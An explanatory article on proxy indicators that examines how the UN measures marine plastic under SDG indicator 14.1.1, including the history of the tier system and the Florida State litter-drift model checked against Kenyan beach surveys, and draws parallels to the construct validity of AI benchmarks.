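# Proxy indicators for targets that cannot yet be measured: marine plastic under SDG 14 and AI evaluation

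## Targets, indicators and proxies

Target 14.1 is the marine pollution target in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which all 193 UN member states adopted in 2015, mostly with a deadline of 2030. It commits governments to "prevent and significantly reduce marine pollution of all kinds" by 2025, particularly pollution "from land-based activities, including marine debris and nutrient pollution". *Conserve and sustainably use the oceans, seas and marine resources*, the official page of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), lists one indicator for the target, 14.1.1, which has two parts: "(a) Index of coastal eutrophication; and (b) plastic debris density".

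Nobody can weigh all the plastic in the sea, so governments and scientists use proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people cannot measure, on the assumption that the two move together. For example, litter on a beach stands in for litter in the water. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) also use proxies. They use a model's score on exam questions as a sign of how well it reasons, and its behaviour in staged scenarios as a sign of how it will behave once people rely on it. In both fields, several steps separate the published number from what people care about, and errors can enter at any of them.

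### Goals, targets, indicators and tiers

The SDGs are organised into goals, targets and indicators. The 17 goals, of which Goal 14 covers the oceans, contain 169 targets, each stating an outcome that governments want. An indicator is the quantity officially chosen to show progress towards a target. Indicator 14.1.1, for example, is the first indicator for the first target of Goal 14. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* currently lists 234 indicators in 251 entries, because thirteen appear under more than one target.

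Diplomats negotiated the targets. The Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), a body of national statistical offices with international organisations as observers, chose the indicators but could not change the targets. Only about 30 per cent of the targets contain an explicit numerical level to reach, according to IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026). Target 14.1 has a deadline but no such number. It calls for marine pollution to be "significantly" reduced, which could mean by a tenth or by a half, and it gives no starting year.

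Each indicator also has a custodian agency, an international body that develops the method, collects figures from countries and makes them comparable, helps countries improve their own statistics, calculates regional and global totals, and sends the results to the UN's global SDG database. The custodian for 14.1.1 is the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Where a country has no usable figure, the custodian may estimate one. Under IAEG-SDGs' *Guidelines on Data Flows and Global Data Reporting for Sustainable Development Goals* (2018), the agency shows the estimate to the country, which has a month to object. If the country does not reply after a reminder, the agency treats this as agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, the estimate stays out of the database, though the agency may still use it in the regional and global totals.

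The IAEG-SDGs grade every indicator by how ready it is for use:

- **Tier I**: the indicator is conceptually clear and has an internationally established methodology and available standards. Countries regularly produce the data, and those that do make up at least 50 per cent of countries, and of the population, in every region to which the indicator applies.
- **Tier II**: the indicator is conceptually clear and has an internationally established methodology and available standards, but countries do not regularly produce the data.
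- **Tier III**: the indicator has no internationally established methodology or standards yet, but work to develop or test them is under way or planned.

Tier III has been empty since March 2020. As of 30 March 2026, IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) put 165 indicators in Tier I and 61 in Tier II, with 8 more whose components fall into different tiers. The tier criteria cover an indicator's method and data supply, but not how well it fits its target. An indicator could have an agreed method and data from nearly every country and still be a poor guide to the outcome that governments promised.

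### From a target to a published number

The route from an aim to a figure has five steps. The table follows one example from the sea and one from AI.

| Step | Marine plastic | Mathematical ability of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Much less marine pollution | A model that reasons reliably about mathematics |
| Part chosen for measurement | Density of plastic debris | Solving exam problems |
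| Proxy | Plastic items lying on beaches | Share of exam problems answered correctly |
| Data | Counts from the stretches of beach that people surveyed | The model's answers to one particular set of questions |
| Published figure | Average number of items per 100 square metres | A percentage score |

Each step from target to indicator to proxy leaves something out. Target 14.1 covers pollution "of all kinds", while indicator 14.1.1 covers only nutrients and plastic, so an oil spill would not change either part of the indicator. In AI evaluation, convenience often shapes the choice of measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies that test AI, warns that automatic grading can steer evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

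In the plastic example, the weak step is inferring how much plastic is in the sea from how much is on the beach. UNEP notes in the *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), the official description of 14.1.1, that litter collects on shorelines because of currents, waves, wind and river outflows, and also because people drop it there. Even an accurate beach count can therefore change without a matching change at sea. If a town puts bins along its beach, the count falls, but the plastic already floating offshore remains. If an onshore storm strands floating plastic, the count rises, although the water holds, if anything, slightly less than before.

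The AI example can fail at the data step. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 tests of language models, uses the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that a student can handle on paper, and the review points out that a model's score on them would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers. Even if the marking is perfect, the questions are an unrepresentative sample of the mathematics that someone might want a model to do.

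### Four kinds of number

Direct measurements, samples, proxies and modelled estimates are worth distinguishing because each is prone to different kinds of error, though people often conflate them when discussing indicators.

A direct measurement is a reading of the quantity itself. Ocean acidity, the subject of target 14.3, can be measured directly with a pH sensor, which reads the acidity of the water around a monitoring station. No country can put a sensor in every cubic metre of sea, so the indicator averages readings from a set of stations. These stations are a sample, a part that people observe to learn about the whole. By UN DESA's count, the number of stations rose from 178 in 2021 to 906 in 2026. Coverage is still patchy, but the obvious remedy is to take more readings in better-chosen places.

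A proxy is a different quantity from the one people want to know about, and extra readings do not change that. A modelled estimate is a number that someone calculates from other data and assumptions, without observing the thing itself. The first half of indicator 14.1.1 is both at once. Eutrophication is the overgrowth of algae and other plants in water that receives too many nutrients, mostly from farm runoff and sewage. The index estimates the risk of it at a river mouth. Where nitrogen is the nutrient that limits growth, the formula is:

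ICEP = [N / (14 × 16) − Si / (28 × 20)] × 106 × 12

N and Si are the kilograms of nitrogen and dissolved silica that the river delivers per day for each square kilometre of its basin. Dividing by 14 and 28, the atomic weights of nitrogen and silicon, converts these weights to relative numbers of atoms. The 16, 20 and 106 are the numbers of nitrogen, silicon and carbon atoms for each phosphorus atom in diatoms, the common algae that build shells of silica. Multiplying by 12 converts the carbon back to a weight. Where phosphorus is the limit, P / 31 replaces the nitrogen term. A river that delivered 10 kilograms of nitrogen and 5 of silica would score about 45 kilograms of carbon per square kilometre per day. A score above zero means there is more nitrogen than the diatoms can use, and the index is based on the assumption that potentially harmful algae will grow on the surplus.

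Calculating this number does not require observing algae. The nutrient loads come from land-based data such as fertiliser use and population density. The *SDG indicator metadata* describes the result as a modelled number indicating risk.

The same figure can belong to more than one of the four kinds, depending on what it is used to claim. Suppose volunteers find 40 pieces of plastic on 100 square metres of sand one morning. The 40 is a direct measurement of that patch at that time. It is one item in a sample if it is used to describe the country's beaches. UNEP recommends using a geospatial model to fill in the unsurveyed coast and produce a national average, which is a modelled estimate. All of these figures are proxies when they are used as evidence about the sea. Surveying twice as many beaches would reduce the uncertainty about beaches, but not about how beaches relate to the water.

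The UN's labels do not match these distinctions. UNEP sorts the data for 14.1.1 into Level 1, global products from satellites and models, and Level 2, data that countries supply. The levels mainly show who supplied a number, not whether it was observed or estimated, since Level 2 also includes eutrophication models that countries run themselves. The global database has a field for whether a country produced a figure or an international agency estimated it, but filling in that field is optional under the United Nations' *Guidelines for the Global Data Structure Definition for Sustainable Development Goals Indicators* (2021).

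### Benchmarks and evaluation suites

AI systems are usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon (the thing of interest), a task and a metric. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. The questions are a sample, since many more of the same kind could have been written. The score is also a proxy, because people use multi-step mathematical reasoning for more than grade-school word problems.

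An evaluation suite is a collection of tests used together to judge a model. It may combine capability benchmarks with propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and with red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses. The vocabulary is not settled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole collection, but acknowledges that others call the first a "benchmark" and the second an "evaluation".

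No test measures a trait like honesty as directly as a sensor measures acidity. One reason is that honesty depends on how a model's output relates to the information it has. A model that gives the wrong dose for a medicine may lack the right figure, or it may have the right figure and give a false one anyway. The output is the same in both cases, but only the second is dishonest. Engineers can record every number inside the model while it produces the answer, but there is no agreed way to measure honesty from those numbers. A trait also includes how the model would behave across an enormous range of situations, including ones where nobody is checking, and a test can cover only some of them.

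General ability poses a different problem because it summarizes performance over many tasks, and somebody has to decide which tasks count and how much. Two reasonable test suites could rank the same two models in opposite orders, and there is no independent measurement to show which ranking is right.

### Construct validity and ground truth

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe personality directly either. They call such an abstract quality a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon being measured.

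Researchers can check a proxy in several ways, whether it is a beach litter count or a language model's test score. Content validity is how fully the proxy covers the target. Beach counts have low content validity as a measure of marine plastic because they leave out the seabed and the open water. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If beach counts are a good guide to plastic at sea, they should rise and fall with what trawl nets collect offshore. Discriminant validity is the lack of a link with factors that should be irrelevant, so a beach count that mostly followed the number of tourists would fail. Predictive validity is how well the proxy forecasts later results, such as how well a model with a high coding score does on real software work the following month.

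The best check on a proxy is to compare it with ground truth, meaning direct observation of the target. Ground truth is often available for a small part of the problem. A ship can take water samples to test what a satellite image suggests about algae, and the *SDG indicator metadata* recommends that countries use their own measurements in this way. An answer key provides ground truth for each question on a mathematics test. When a second AI model does the grading, evaluators can compare its grades with those of human experts on a subset of answers. These checks show whether the grades are right, but not whether the questions measure mathematical reasoning.

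Construct validity can also change with use. A number that tracked its target well may track it less closely once money or reputation depends on it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to lose its connection to the target once people, institutions or training processes start optimising the proxy.

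## How the UN adopted a marine pollution target it could not measure

Governments settled the wording of target 14.1, like that of all 169 targets, before anyone had chosen a way to measure it, and then ruled out changing the wording. IAEG-SDGs reconstruct this sequence in their March 2026 review. Many of the 26 experts on the review team had helped to build the framework, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

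### Targets first, indicators second

An Open Working Group of UN member states drafted the goals and targets in 13 sessions between January 2013 and September 2014. From January to September 2015, a second round of negotiations turned the draft into the 2030 Agenda, the resolution that contains the SDGs. Delegates could refine the targets, on the understanding that they would not change the substance. Governments had bargained over the targets as a package, and the resolution called for preserving their "political balance, integration and ambition". Reopening one target to make it measurable would have given other governments a reason to reopen theirs.

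Statisticians wrote 29 technical notes for the Working Group, matched possible indicators to the draft targets and checked which data existed. In 2013 a UN task team advised that targets should, as far as possible, be "quantifiable and time-bound". But according to IAEG-SDGs, most of this was voluntary advice or a reply to a request at short notice, and negotiators were free to ignore it. Statisticians also believed they should not define or alter targets that politicians had negotiated. That rule protects official statistics from politics, but it also meant that the people who knew what countries could measure had no vote on the wording.

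The UN Statistical Commission, in which national statistical offices agree on international standards, created the expert group in March 2015 and wanted a full set of indicators within a year. The group first met in June, which left it nine months. It started from 304 provisional indicators, which statistical offices in 70 countries had quickly checked for feasibility. Three open consultations between August and December brought in more than 12,000 comments. The group had hoped for one indicator per target, but gave up on this because so many targets covered several things at once. Target 14.1 still ended up with a single indicator, but only because the group put two quantities with no common scale, nutrients and plastic, under one indicator number.

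The work was described as technical, but it was also political. Some members had instructions from their governments to oppose sensitive indicators. Some custodian agencies, by contrast, asked national ministries to support indicators whose methods the group doubted. According to IAEG-SDGs, this pressure eased over time. The Commission accepted a first version of the framework in March 2016 and a year later adopted a refined version, which the General Assembly endorsed in July 2017. By then, almost two of the ten years set for target 14.1 had passed.

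### What would count as meeting target 14.1

Only about 30 per cent of SDG targets state a level to reach, according to a 2020 paper by Gennari and D'Orazio that IAEG-SDGs cite. One of these is Target 3.1, under which countries are to bring maternal mortality below 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. Anyone with the mortality figure can check whether that target has been met. Target 14.1 can't be checked this way because it states no level.

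The first difficulty is the word "significantly". Diplomats use it to mean "by a lot", which cannot be tested until governments agree on a number. Statisticians use it to mean "by more than chance would explain", which is less demanding and can be tested if someone knows how much the measure varies by chance. If storms and tides make the count on a beach vary by 30 per cent from one year to the next, a fall of 10 per cent between two years is not evidence that pollution has fallen.

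"Reduce marine pollution" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the plastic already in the sea or to the plastic that enters it each year. A bay might hold 100 tonnes of plastic, gain 10 tonnes a year and lose 1. If governments halve the inflow to 5 tonnes, the amount in the water still grows by 4 tonnes a year, so they have reduced pollution only if the target refers to inflow. UN usage does not settle which is meant. Density measures the plastic already there, but UNEP's *SDG Indicator 14.1.1*, the agency's page on the indicator, gives the issue to monitor as "plastic leakage", which is an inflow.

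Progress on reducing marine pollution "of all kinds" is hard to assess even for the two kinds that the indicator covers, because governments never agreed how to weigh one against the other. If nutrient pollution rose by a fifth while plastic fell by a third, nobody could say whether marine pollution as a whole had gone down.

The target also says "in particular from land-based activities", and checking this clause requires tracing litter to its source. A bottle on a beach may have come down a river, fallen off a ship or been left there by a visitor. Tracing is possible for some objects, such as fishing gear, but rarely for fragments.

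The missing baseline is the hardest gap to fill. Satellites have recorded the colour of the sea for decades, so researchers can still estimate how much algae the water held in 2015, but nobody can now count the litter on a beach that was not surveyed that year. The target also has no unit. The United Nations lists separate plastic series in tonnes, in percentages and in items per square kilometre, and these can change by different amounts. If a crew removed one heavy fishing net and left a hundred bottle caps, the tonnage would fall a great deal and the item count hardly at all.

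To show that even the plastic half of the target had been met, someone would have to choose one quantity and unit, and measure it by the same method in an agreed starting year and again in 2025. They would also need to know the error in both figures, and show that the fall was larger than the error and reached a threshold that governments had accepted in advance. UNEP could supply the method but not the threshold, which belonged in the target, and the target could no longer be changed.

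### From 83 Tier III indicators to none

When the expert group introduced the tiers in 2016, more than a third of the framework started in Tier III.

| | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed tiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 | 230 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 232 |
| November 2025 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

The group had no written criteria for what a method had to achieve before its indicator could leave Tier III until March 2017, when it issued them at a meeting in Ottawa. In a 2019 paper for a congress of statisticians, Gennari and colleagues judged these criteria clearly stricter than the unwritten ones. In particular, agencies now had to have run pilot tests in a regionally balanced sample of countries. The group did turn requests down. In October 2019 it passed six of the seven Tier III indicators it considered.

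Twenty indicators remained in Tier III by 6 December 2019, according to the IAEG-SDGs' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2019). Three had nearly finished methods, while the other 17 had stalled or had never had a custodian agency. The group proposed replacements, revisions and a few deletions for those 17. Tier III therefore emptied because agencies developed methods for most of its indicators and the group rewrote the list to deal with the rest.

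Some of that rewriting made the indicators easier to fill in but less relevant. Under target 12.a, the group proposed replacing a measure of support for research into sustainable consumption and production with installed renewable energy capacity per person. It also proposed dropping children under two, the age group for which no method existed, from an indicator of early childhood development. Target 11.c, on helping the least developed countries construct resilient buildings from local materials, lost its only indicator because the group could not find a substitute. The old indicator's Tier III status had shown that a method was missing, but after the deletion the gap no longer appeared in the tier counts.

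### How indicator 14.1.1 left Tier III

In July 2018 indicator 14.1.1 was still in Tier III, and UNEP had a work plan for moving it out of that tier. The agency had compared the methods used by the 18 Regional Seas programmes, through which neighbouring coastal countries manage shared waters. Most programmes collected data on beach litter, though not all used the same method. Three had indicators for plastic in the water, and three, all European, had indicators for plastic on the seabed. Data on plastic swallowed by seabirds and other animals were still experimental.

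Some of these methods would be hard for developing countries to use, so UNEP planned to combine national measurements with satellite images and global models. It expected to finish the method by March 2019 and to need no intergovernmental approval except from the Regional Seas programmes. It had tested the approach in Fiji and Colombia in 2017. Two countries are few for a regionally balanced test, but UNEP had time to add others before the expert group decided.

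Marine scientists were working on the same gap. GESAMP, a UN advisory group on marine pollution, published guidelines for monitoring plastic litter. IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, reported that more uniform methods were expected to help move the indicator into Tier II.

The expert group made that move between July 2018 and March 2020, when the last indicators left Tier III. It made such decisions itself, at meetings or on video calls. Indicator 14.1.1 was not among the 36 major changes the group proposed in December 2019, so it was not one of the 17 stalled cases. Either it had already passed by then or it was one of the three with a nearly finished method.

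The indicator's wording changed separately, in two steps. Its original name was "Index of coastal eutrophication and floating plastic debris density". In December 2019 the expert group proposed only to label the two halves (a) and (b), and the text the United Nations published kept the word "floating". The Statistical Commission took up the proposals in March 2020. Its decision 51/101 became the mandate for the group's work that year, which included further refinements to indicators, according to IAEG-SDGs' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* on 2020. The plastic half was redefined in July, and by September its name in UNEP's *Indicator 14.1.1* (2020) was "plastic debris density".

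The likely reason is that only three regional programmes monitored plastic in the water, while most monitored beaches, as UNEP had found in 2018. The new name makes a beach count a measurement of the indicator, when before it was at best a stand-in. A fair argument for the change is that the target refers to "marine debris", which includes plastic that has sunk or washed ashore. But the change added no information about plastic in the water.

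### An agreed method is not yet data

A method specifies, for example, which stretch of beach to walk, what to pick up and how to calculate the average. People must follow it in enough places to produce data, and more than once to show a trend. An indicator can reach Tier II with only a method, before anyone has collected data.

The delay mattered for marine plastic because the deadline was early, in 2025. UNEP planned to update the global satellite products every year and to collect national data every five years. On that schedule, a country that began in 2020 would have its second figure in 2025 and no data from the first half of the period, while a country that began in 2022 would have its second figure two years after the deadline.

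The IAEG-SDGs treats the end of Tier III as proof that rapid progress is possible when coordination is strong, and much evidence supports this. International statistical standards normally take years to agree, but agencies cleared about sixty indicators from Tier III in about four years. They also agreed on a method for counting deaths in armed conflict, although governments do not always welcome such figures. Tier I grew from 83 indicators to 165, and relabelling cannot explain most of that growth because Tier I requires regular data from countries.

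On the less flattering reading, the group abolished a category while much of the problem remained. The IAEG-SDGs itself writes that many of the more complex indicators still "face data gaps or rely on proxy measures", even though their methods are now agreed. Almost 70 per cent of indicators have good coverage by one count, but only about 55 per cent have enough country-level data by another.

Each reading is right about some indicators, but the second seems closer to the truth for 14.1.1. UNEP did develop a method, and acknowledged in 2018 that it would need refining. But the method allowed satellites and models to supply global figures before many countries had counted any litter, so a move to Tier II showed very little about how much anyone had observed.

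### The 2025 review

The framework's second and last scheduled review ended in 2025, the deadline year for target 14.1, and its rules were stricter than those of 2016. Under the criteria in IAEG-SDGs' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2024), a proposed indicator needed an agreed method and data for at least 40 per cent of countries and of the population in the regions where it was relevant. The group would not consider Tier III proposals, and it aimed to keep the number of indicators the same. It received 68 proposals, put 15 out for public consultation and recommended 11 changes.

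The United Nations' *List of 2025 Comprehensive Review proposals (68) received* contains no proposals on Goal 14. UNEP submitted two proposals on other goals but none on its own marine pollution indicator. It may have been satisfied with 14.1.1, or it may have concluded that no better measure of marine plastic could pass the 40 per cent test.

The only proposal about plastic came from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which wanted an indicator for the impacts of plastics and microplastics under Goal 15, on land ecosystems. UNDP attached it to target 15.8, which was a poor fit because that target is about invasive species. The expert group rejected the proposal because it had no metadata and it was uncertain whether data would be available. The decision was right under the rules, since UNDP had stated the need for an indicator but not how to calculate one. But indicator 14.1.1 had no agreed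 method in 2016 and would have failed the same test. Marine plastic had entered the framework when an indicator could be accepted without a method, and that was no longer possible.

Doubts about whether data were available were among the reasons for refusing 23 of the 53 proposals that did not reach the public consultation. Some complaints that an indicator no longer fitted its target also failed. Belarus objected to using bank branches and cash machines to measure access to financial services, because people who bank online need neither. According to the United Nations, the group kept the indicator on the grounds that many people in developing countries still depend on both. The indicator suited some countries better than others, which is a common difficulty with a single global proxy.

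Two of the changes that IAEG-SDGs did recommend show that the rules favored indicators with more data over indicators closer to the target's wording. Target 4.6 covers literacy and numeracy, and its indicator had measured proficiency in both. Singapore asked for a replacement because few countries had data, and the new indicator is the literacy rate alone. Target 11.c, which had lost its first indicator five years earlier, got a new one that counts aid for urban infrastructure but does not measure whether anyone used local materials.

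The IAEG-SDGs also looked at the indicators with data coverage below 30 per cent. It recommended keeping them until 2030 but warned that some might be too complex or too costly for countries to compile. For whatever follows the SDGs, it advised considering simpler alternatives that keep to the spirit of a target without "capturing every nuance", which amounts to recommending proxies.

### Whether a target should wait for its measure

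If governments had limited the SDGs to what they could measure well in 2015, they would probably have left out marine plastic and conflict deaths. The main argument for adopting such targets anyway is that they create demand for data. An official indicator gets a custodian agency with a deadline for developing a method, and a ministry that wants money for beach surveys can point to an international commitment. In 2018 UNEP expected countries to collect more information as marine litter became a global priority. The SDG database grew from 330,000 data points in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025, according to IAEG-SDGs.

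That growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of it consists of finer breakdowns, such as by sex or age, which may not cover any new subject. Concern about marine plastic was also rising for other reasons, so countries might have begun to count it without target 14.1. Conflict deaths are a better example, because the framework led to an international method for counting them even though governments had reasons to avoid doing so.

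The first argument against adopting a target that cannot yet be measured is that it can create demand for data without providing the money to collect it. An early estimate put the cost of monitoring the SDGs at $1 billion a year. A 2016 estimate put it at nearly $3 billion a year for 144 low- and middle-income countries, and covered only indicators in Tiers I and II, which already had methods. Governments and agencies expected more funding for measurement after 2015, but the IAEG-SDGs reports that most of it never arrived.

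A target with no threshold also makes governments harder to hold accountable, because none can clearly fail or meet it. When a target lacks a number, a direction or a baseline, organisations such as the UN and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, may use different methods to assess the same progress and reach different conclusions. Statisticians had warned about poorly defined targets before 2015 because they had seen the same problem with the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's previous set.

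Both sides tend to confuse stating a quantity with being able to measure it. Target 14.1 stated no quantity and had no method of measurement, but only the missing method was unavoidable in 2015. Governments could have promised to cut the weight of plastic entering the sea each year to half its 2015 level. Nobody could have measured that at the time, but UNEP would have known what kind of method to develop, and countries would have had a reason to start recording a baseline at once.

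It is unclear whether 193 governments would have signed such a promise. Some may have accepted target 14.1 because nobody could hold them to it. If so, the choice in 2015 was between a vague target and none, and the vague target at least led to a method.

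## How modelled plastic density is calculated

The main global figures for plastic under indicator 14.1.1 come from a computer model of drifting litter, which oceanographers at Florida State University built with funding from UNEP. They released virtual particles along the world's coasts to represent the estimated plastic waste that each country fails to manage, then simulated how currents and winds would carry the particles for up to ten years. UNEP can therefore publish figures even for countries where nobody has surveyed a beach.

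In *Tracking Marine Litter With a Global Ocean Model*, Chassignet, Xu and Zavala-Romero (2021) set out to find where the litter that a country releases goes and where the litter on a country's coast comes from. Measuring progress on Target 14.1 instead requires knowing whether there is less plastic in the sea than before. The modelled series also don't quite match the indicator's name, "plastic debris density", which suggests an amount per unit of area. They are in tonnes and percentages, such as the share of a country's litter that ends up on beaches.

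### From waste statistics to tonnes in the sea

There are few direct measurements of plastic entering the sea, so the model starts from other researchers' modelled estimates. Most of these follow a method that Jambeck and colleagues published in 2015. They multiplied the waste that each person produces by the share that is plastic and by the share that people litter or dispose of inadequately. For people living within 50 kilometres of the sea, this gave 31.9 million tonnes of mismanaged plastic waste in 2010. They estimated that 15 to 40 per cent of it, or 4.8 to 12.7 million tonnes, reached the sea.

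Earlier models used cruder proxies. In 2012, Lebreton and colleagues used measures such as coastal population and shipping, assuming that more people and more ships mean more litter. Later work on rivers is more refined but still relies on proxies, because scientists have data for only about 100 of the world's more than a million rivers. According to *Plastic waste discharge to the global ocean constrained by seawater observations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), researchers often relate those data to figures such as population, income, land use and rainfall, then use the relationship to estimate values for the other rivers.

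Chassignet and colleagues used Lebreton and Andrady's 2019 estimate that coastal populations produce 20.5 million tonnes of mismanaged plastic a year. They assumed that 25 per cent of it reaches the sea, which gives 5.1 million tonnes. The figure would be 3.1 million at 15 per cent and 8.2 million at 40 per cent. A separate estimate for rivers added 1.4 million tonnes from inland, more than two thirds of it through 21 rivers, mostly in South and East Asia. The model leaves out litter from ships and fishing boats, which Zhang and colleagues put at about a quarter of the amount from land.

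Roughly 40 per cent of the plastic is denser than seawater. Chassignet and colleagues assumed that this part sinks near the coast and did not track it further. The particles therefore represent the remaining 3.9 million of the 6.5 million tonnes a year.

### Drifting, decaying and stranding

The simulation covers 2010 to 2019. Each month the team released 32,300 particles, 28,713 along coasts and 3,587 at river mouths. Particles from the most polluted coasts represent the most plastic. A cell of coastline that releases between 10 and 100 tonnes a year gets one particle a month, and the number triples with each tenfold step in tonnage. A particle therefore represents about 4 tonnes in a cell with 50 tonnes a year, and about 150 tonnes in a cell with 50,000 tonnes a year, which gets 27 particles a month. Both figures are before subtracting the plastic that sinks.

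The computer moves each particle in one-hour steps. Most of the movement comes from ocean currents. The team took these from a reconstruction of the ocean that combines a circulation model with satellite and buoy readings. It gives currents every three hours, for grid cells about 8 kilometres wide at the equator. To represent wind and waves, the team added 1 per cent of the wind speed to each particle's velocity, so a steady wind of 10 metres per second pushes a particle nearly 9 kilometres a day. They also added a small random movement for turbulence that the grid is too coarse to show.

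Real litter varies in how strongly it responds to wind. An empty bottle floats high and catches the wind, while a waterlogged bag hardly does. Measurements from 23 drifting instruments suggested values between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent. Chassignet and colleagues used a single value because nobody has detailed data on which types of plastic enter the sea where.

Plastic also breaks up in sunlight and waves. The team represented this with exponential decay:

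W(t) = W(0) × e^(−t/5)

W(0) is the weight released and t is the time since release in years. After five years 36.8 per cent of the weight remains, and after ten years 13.5 per cent. Chassignet and colleagues call the function "hypothetical" and chose the five-year timescale after comparing their results with observations. In the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, between California and Hawaii, the model accumulates about 1.4 million tonnes in ten years without decay and about 370,000 tonnes with it. Much of the plastic that the model removes as decayed may still be in the sea as fragments, in the water, on the seabed or inside animals.

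A particle counts as beached if it is on the coast or inland and has moved less than a set distance over the last 30 days of the simulation. The simulated wind and waves cause nearly all of the beaching.

### What the model found, and the check in Kenya

About three quarters of the tracked plastic ended up on beaches and one quarter stayed at sea. The published shares, 75.4 and 25.5 per cent, add up to 100.9 per cent. The first is probably a typo for 74.5 per cent, the figure in Chassignet and colleagues' submitted manuscript.

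The team calls this split robust because it hardly varies with the year of release, but every year used the same stranding rules, so the comparison does not test how much the split depends on them. Zhang and colleagues used a different ocean model and varied the stranding rate from 1 to 25 per cent a day, to cover the extremes suggested by earlier research. The beached share of all plastic entering the sea ranged from 8.1 to 63 per cent. The Florida State result, about 45 per cent once sinking plastic is included, falls within that range, which is wide enough to include many other estimates.

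In the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, the modelled density averaged 65 kilograms per square kilometre from 2017 to 2019. In 2018, Lebreton and colleagues used observations to estimate 50. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team had chosen the decay time with observations in mind. The match also depends on which observations one believes. A 2014 survey of the world's oceans by Cózar and colleagues found at most 1 to 2.5 kilograms per square kilometre, while the 2018 study found up to 342 kilograms per square kilometre of pieces over half a metre alone.

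Each particle is labelled with the country that released it, so the team could tabulate where each country's litter goes. Kenya is their worked case. This is what happened to its plastic in the model between 2010 and 2019:

| Fate by the end of 2019 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Sank near the coast | 23,596 |
| Decayed | 20,234 |
| On Kenyan beaches | about 2,100 |
| On other countries' beaches | about 5,800 |
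| Still at sea | about 7,200 |
| Total released | 58,991 |

In the other direction, 48,304 tonnes from 46 countries reached the Kenyan coast. Tanzania supplied 38 per cent, and Indonesia, India and the Philippines together supplied 43.5 per cent. Kenya's own 2,100 tonnes made up about 4 per cent.

Chassignet and colleagues chose Kenya because they had data there to compare the model's results with. Over ten days in August 2019, participants in a training course collected 1,819 plastic bottles from Kenyan beaches and worked out where they came from. About two thirds, 1,227 bottles, were Kenyan. Among the foreign bottles, the largest numbers came from Tanzania (98) and Indonesia (86), according to COAPS, the Florida State research centre behind the model. These were also the model's two largest foreign sources. The team calls this "reasonable agreement", which is fair for the ranking of foreign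 countries, but the model put Kenya's own share at 4 per cent, far below the 67 per cent found on the beaches.

Three things could each explain part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much. The model follows only plastic that has been in the sea, while many of the Kenyan bottles may have been lying where somebody dropped them. The survey counted bottles, while the model gives the weight of all plastic. An 8-kilometre grid is also poorly suited to simulating a bottle that moves from one beach to the next. The source of the litter matters to Kenya, which would put its money into rubbish collection if most of the litter were its own, and into talks with its neighbours if most of it came from abroad.

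### What makes the modelled figure change

An invented example shows how the first part of the calculation behaves. Suppose a country has 10 million people near the coast, each producing 0.5 kilograms of waste a day. Of that waste, 12 per cent is plastic. People litter or badly dispose of 40 per cent of the plastic, and 25 per cent of that reaches the sea:

10,000,000 × 0.5 kg × 0.12 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 60,000 kg, or 60 tonnes a day

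The country now installs river barriers that catch half of the plastic before it reaches the sea. The real flow falls to 30 tonnes a day, but the modelled figure stays at 60 because none of the five numbers has changed. If the country instead builds no barriers, but its statistical office re-examines the waste data and decides that the mismanaged share is 20 per cent, the modelled figure falls to 30 tonnes while the real flow stays at 60. The second route would be much cheaper for a government under pressure to improve its figure, which is the sort of incentive that Goodhart's law concerns.

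Modellers could lower the 25 per cent to account for the barriers, but the Florida State model applies the same share to every coast in the world. Only the currents and winds vary over time. The waste inputs are fixed, and the model releases the same number of particles every month for ten years. A difference between its results for 2013 and 2018 therefore does not show whether any country managed its waste better.

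Part of any such difference would arise because the simulation began in 2010 with no plastic in the sea, so the amount afloat was bound to rise at first. When the run stopped, 44 per cent of the plastic released in 2019 was still in the water because much of it had not had time to reach a shore.

UNEP's 2021 manual for the ocean indicators, *Understanding the State of the Ocean*, explains that analysts can run the model every year and replace the waste data as better figures become available. Such updates can change the results substantially. In a version described in the manual, which used Jambeck and colleagues' data, 11 per cent of the plastic on Kenyan beaches came from Kenya and 29 per cent from outside the region. In the version that Chassignet and colleagues published, Kenya's share is about 4 per cent, and three Asian countries alone supply 43.5 per cent. These differences reflect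 the change in waste data and possibly other changes to the model, not a change on Kenya's beaches.

Readers may not be able to tell which year's waste a modelled figure is based on. For example, the catalogue entry for UNEP's series *Beach litter originating from national land-based sources ends in the ocean (tonnes)* (2024) lists the date of its last update, 23 February 2024, but not the years the data describe.

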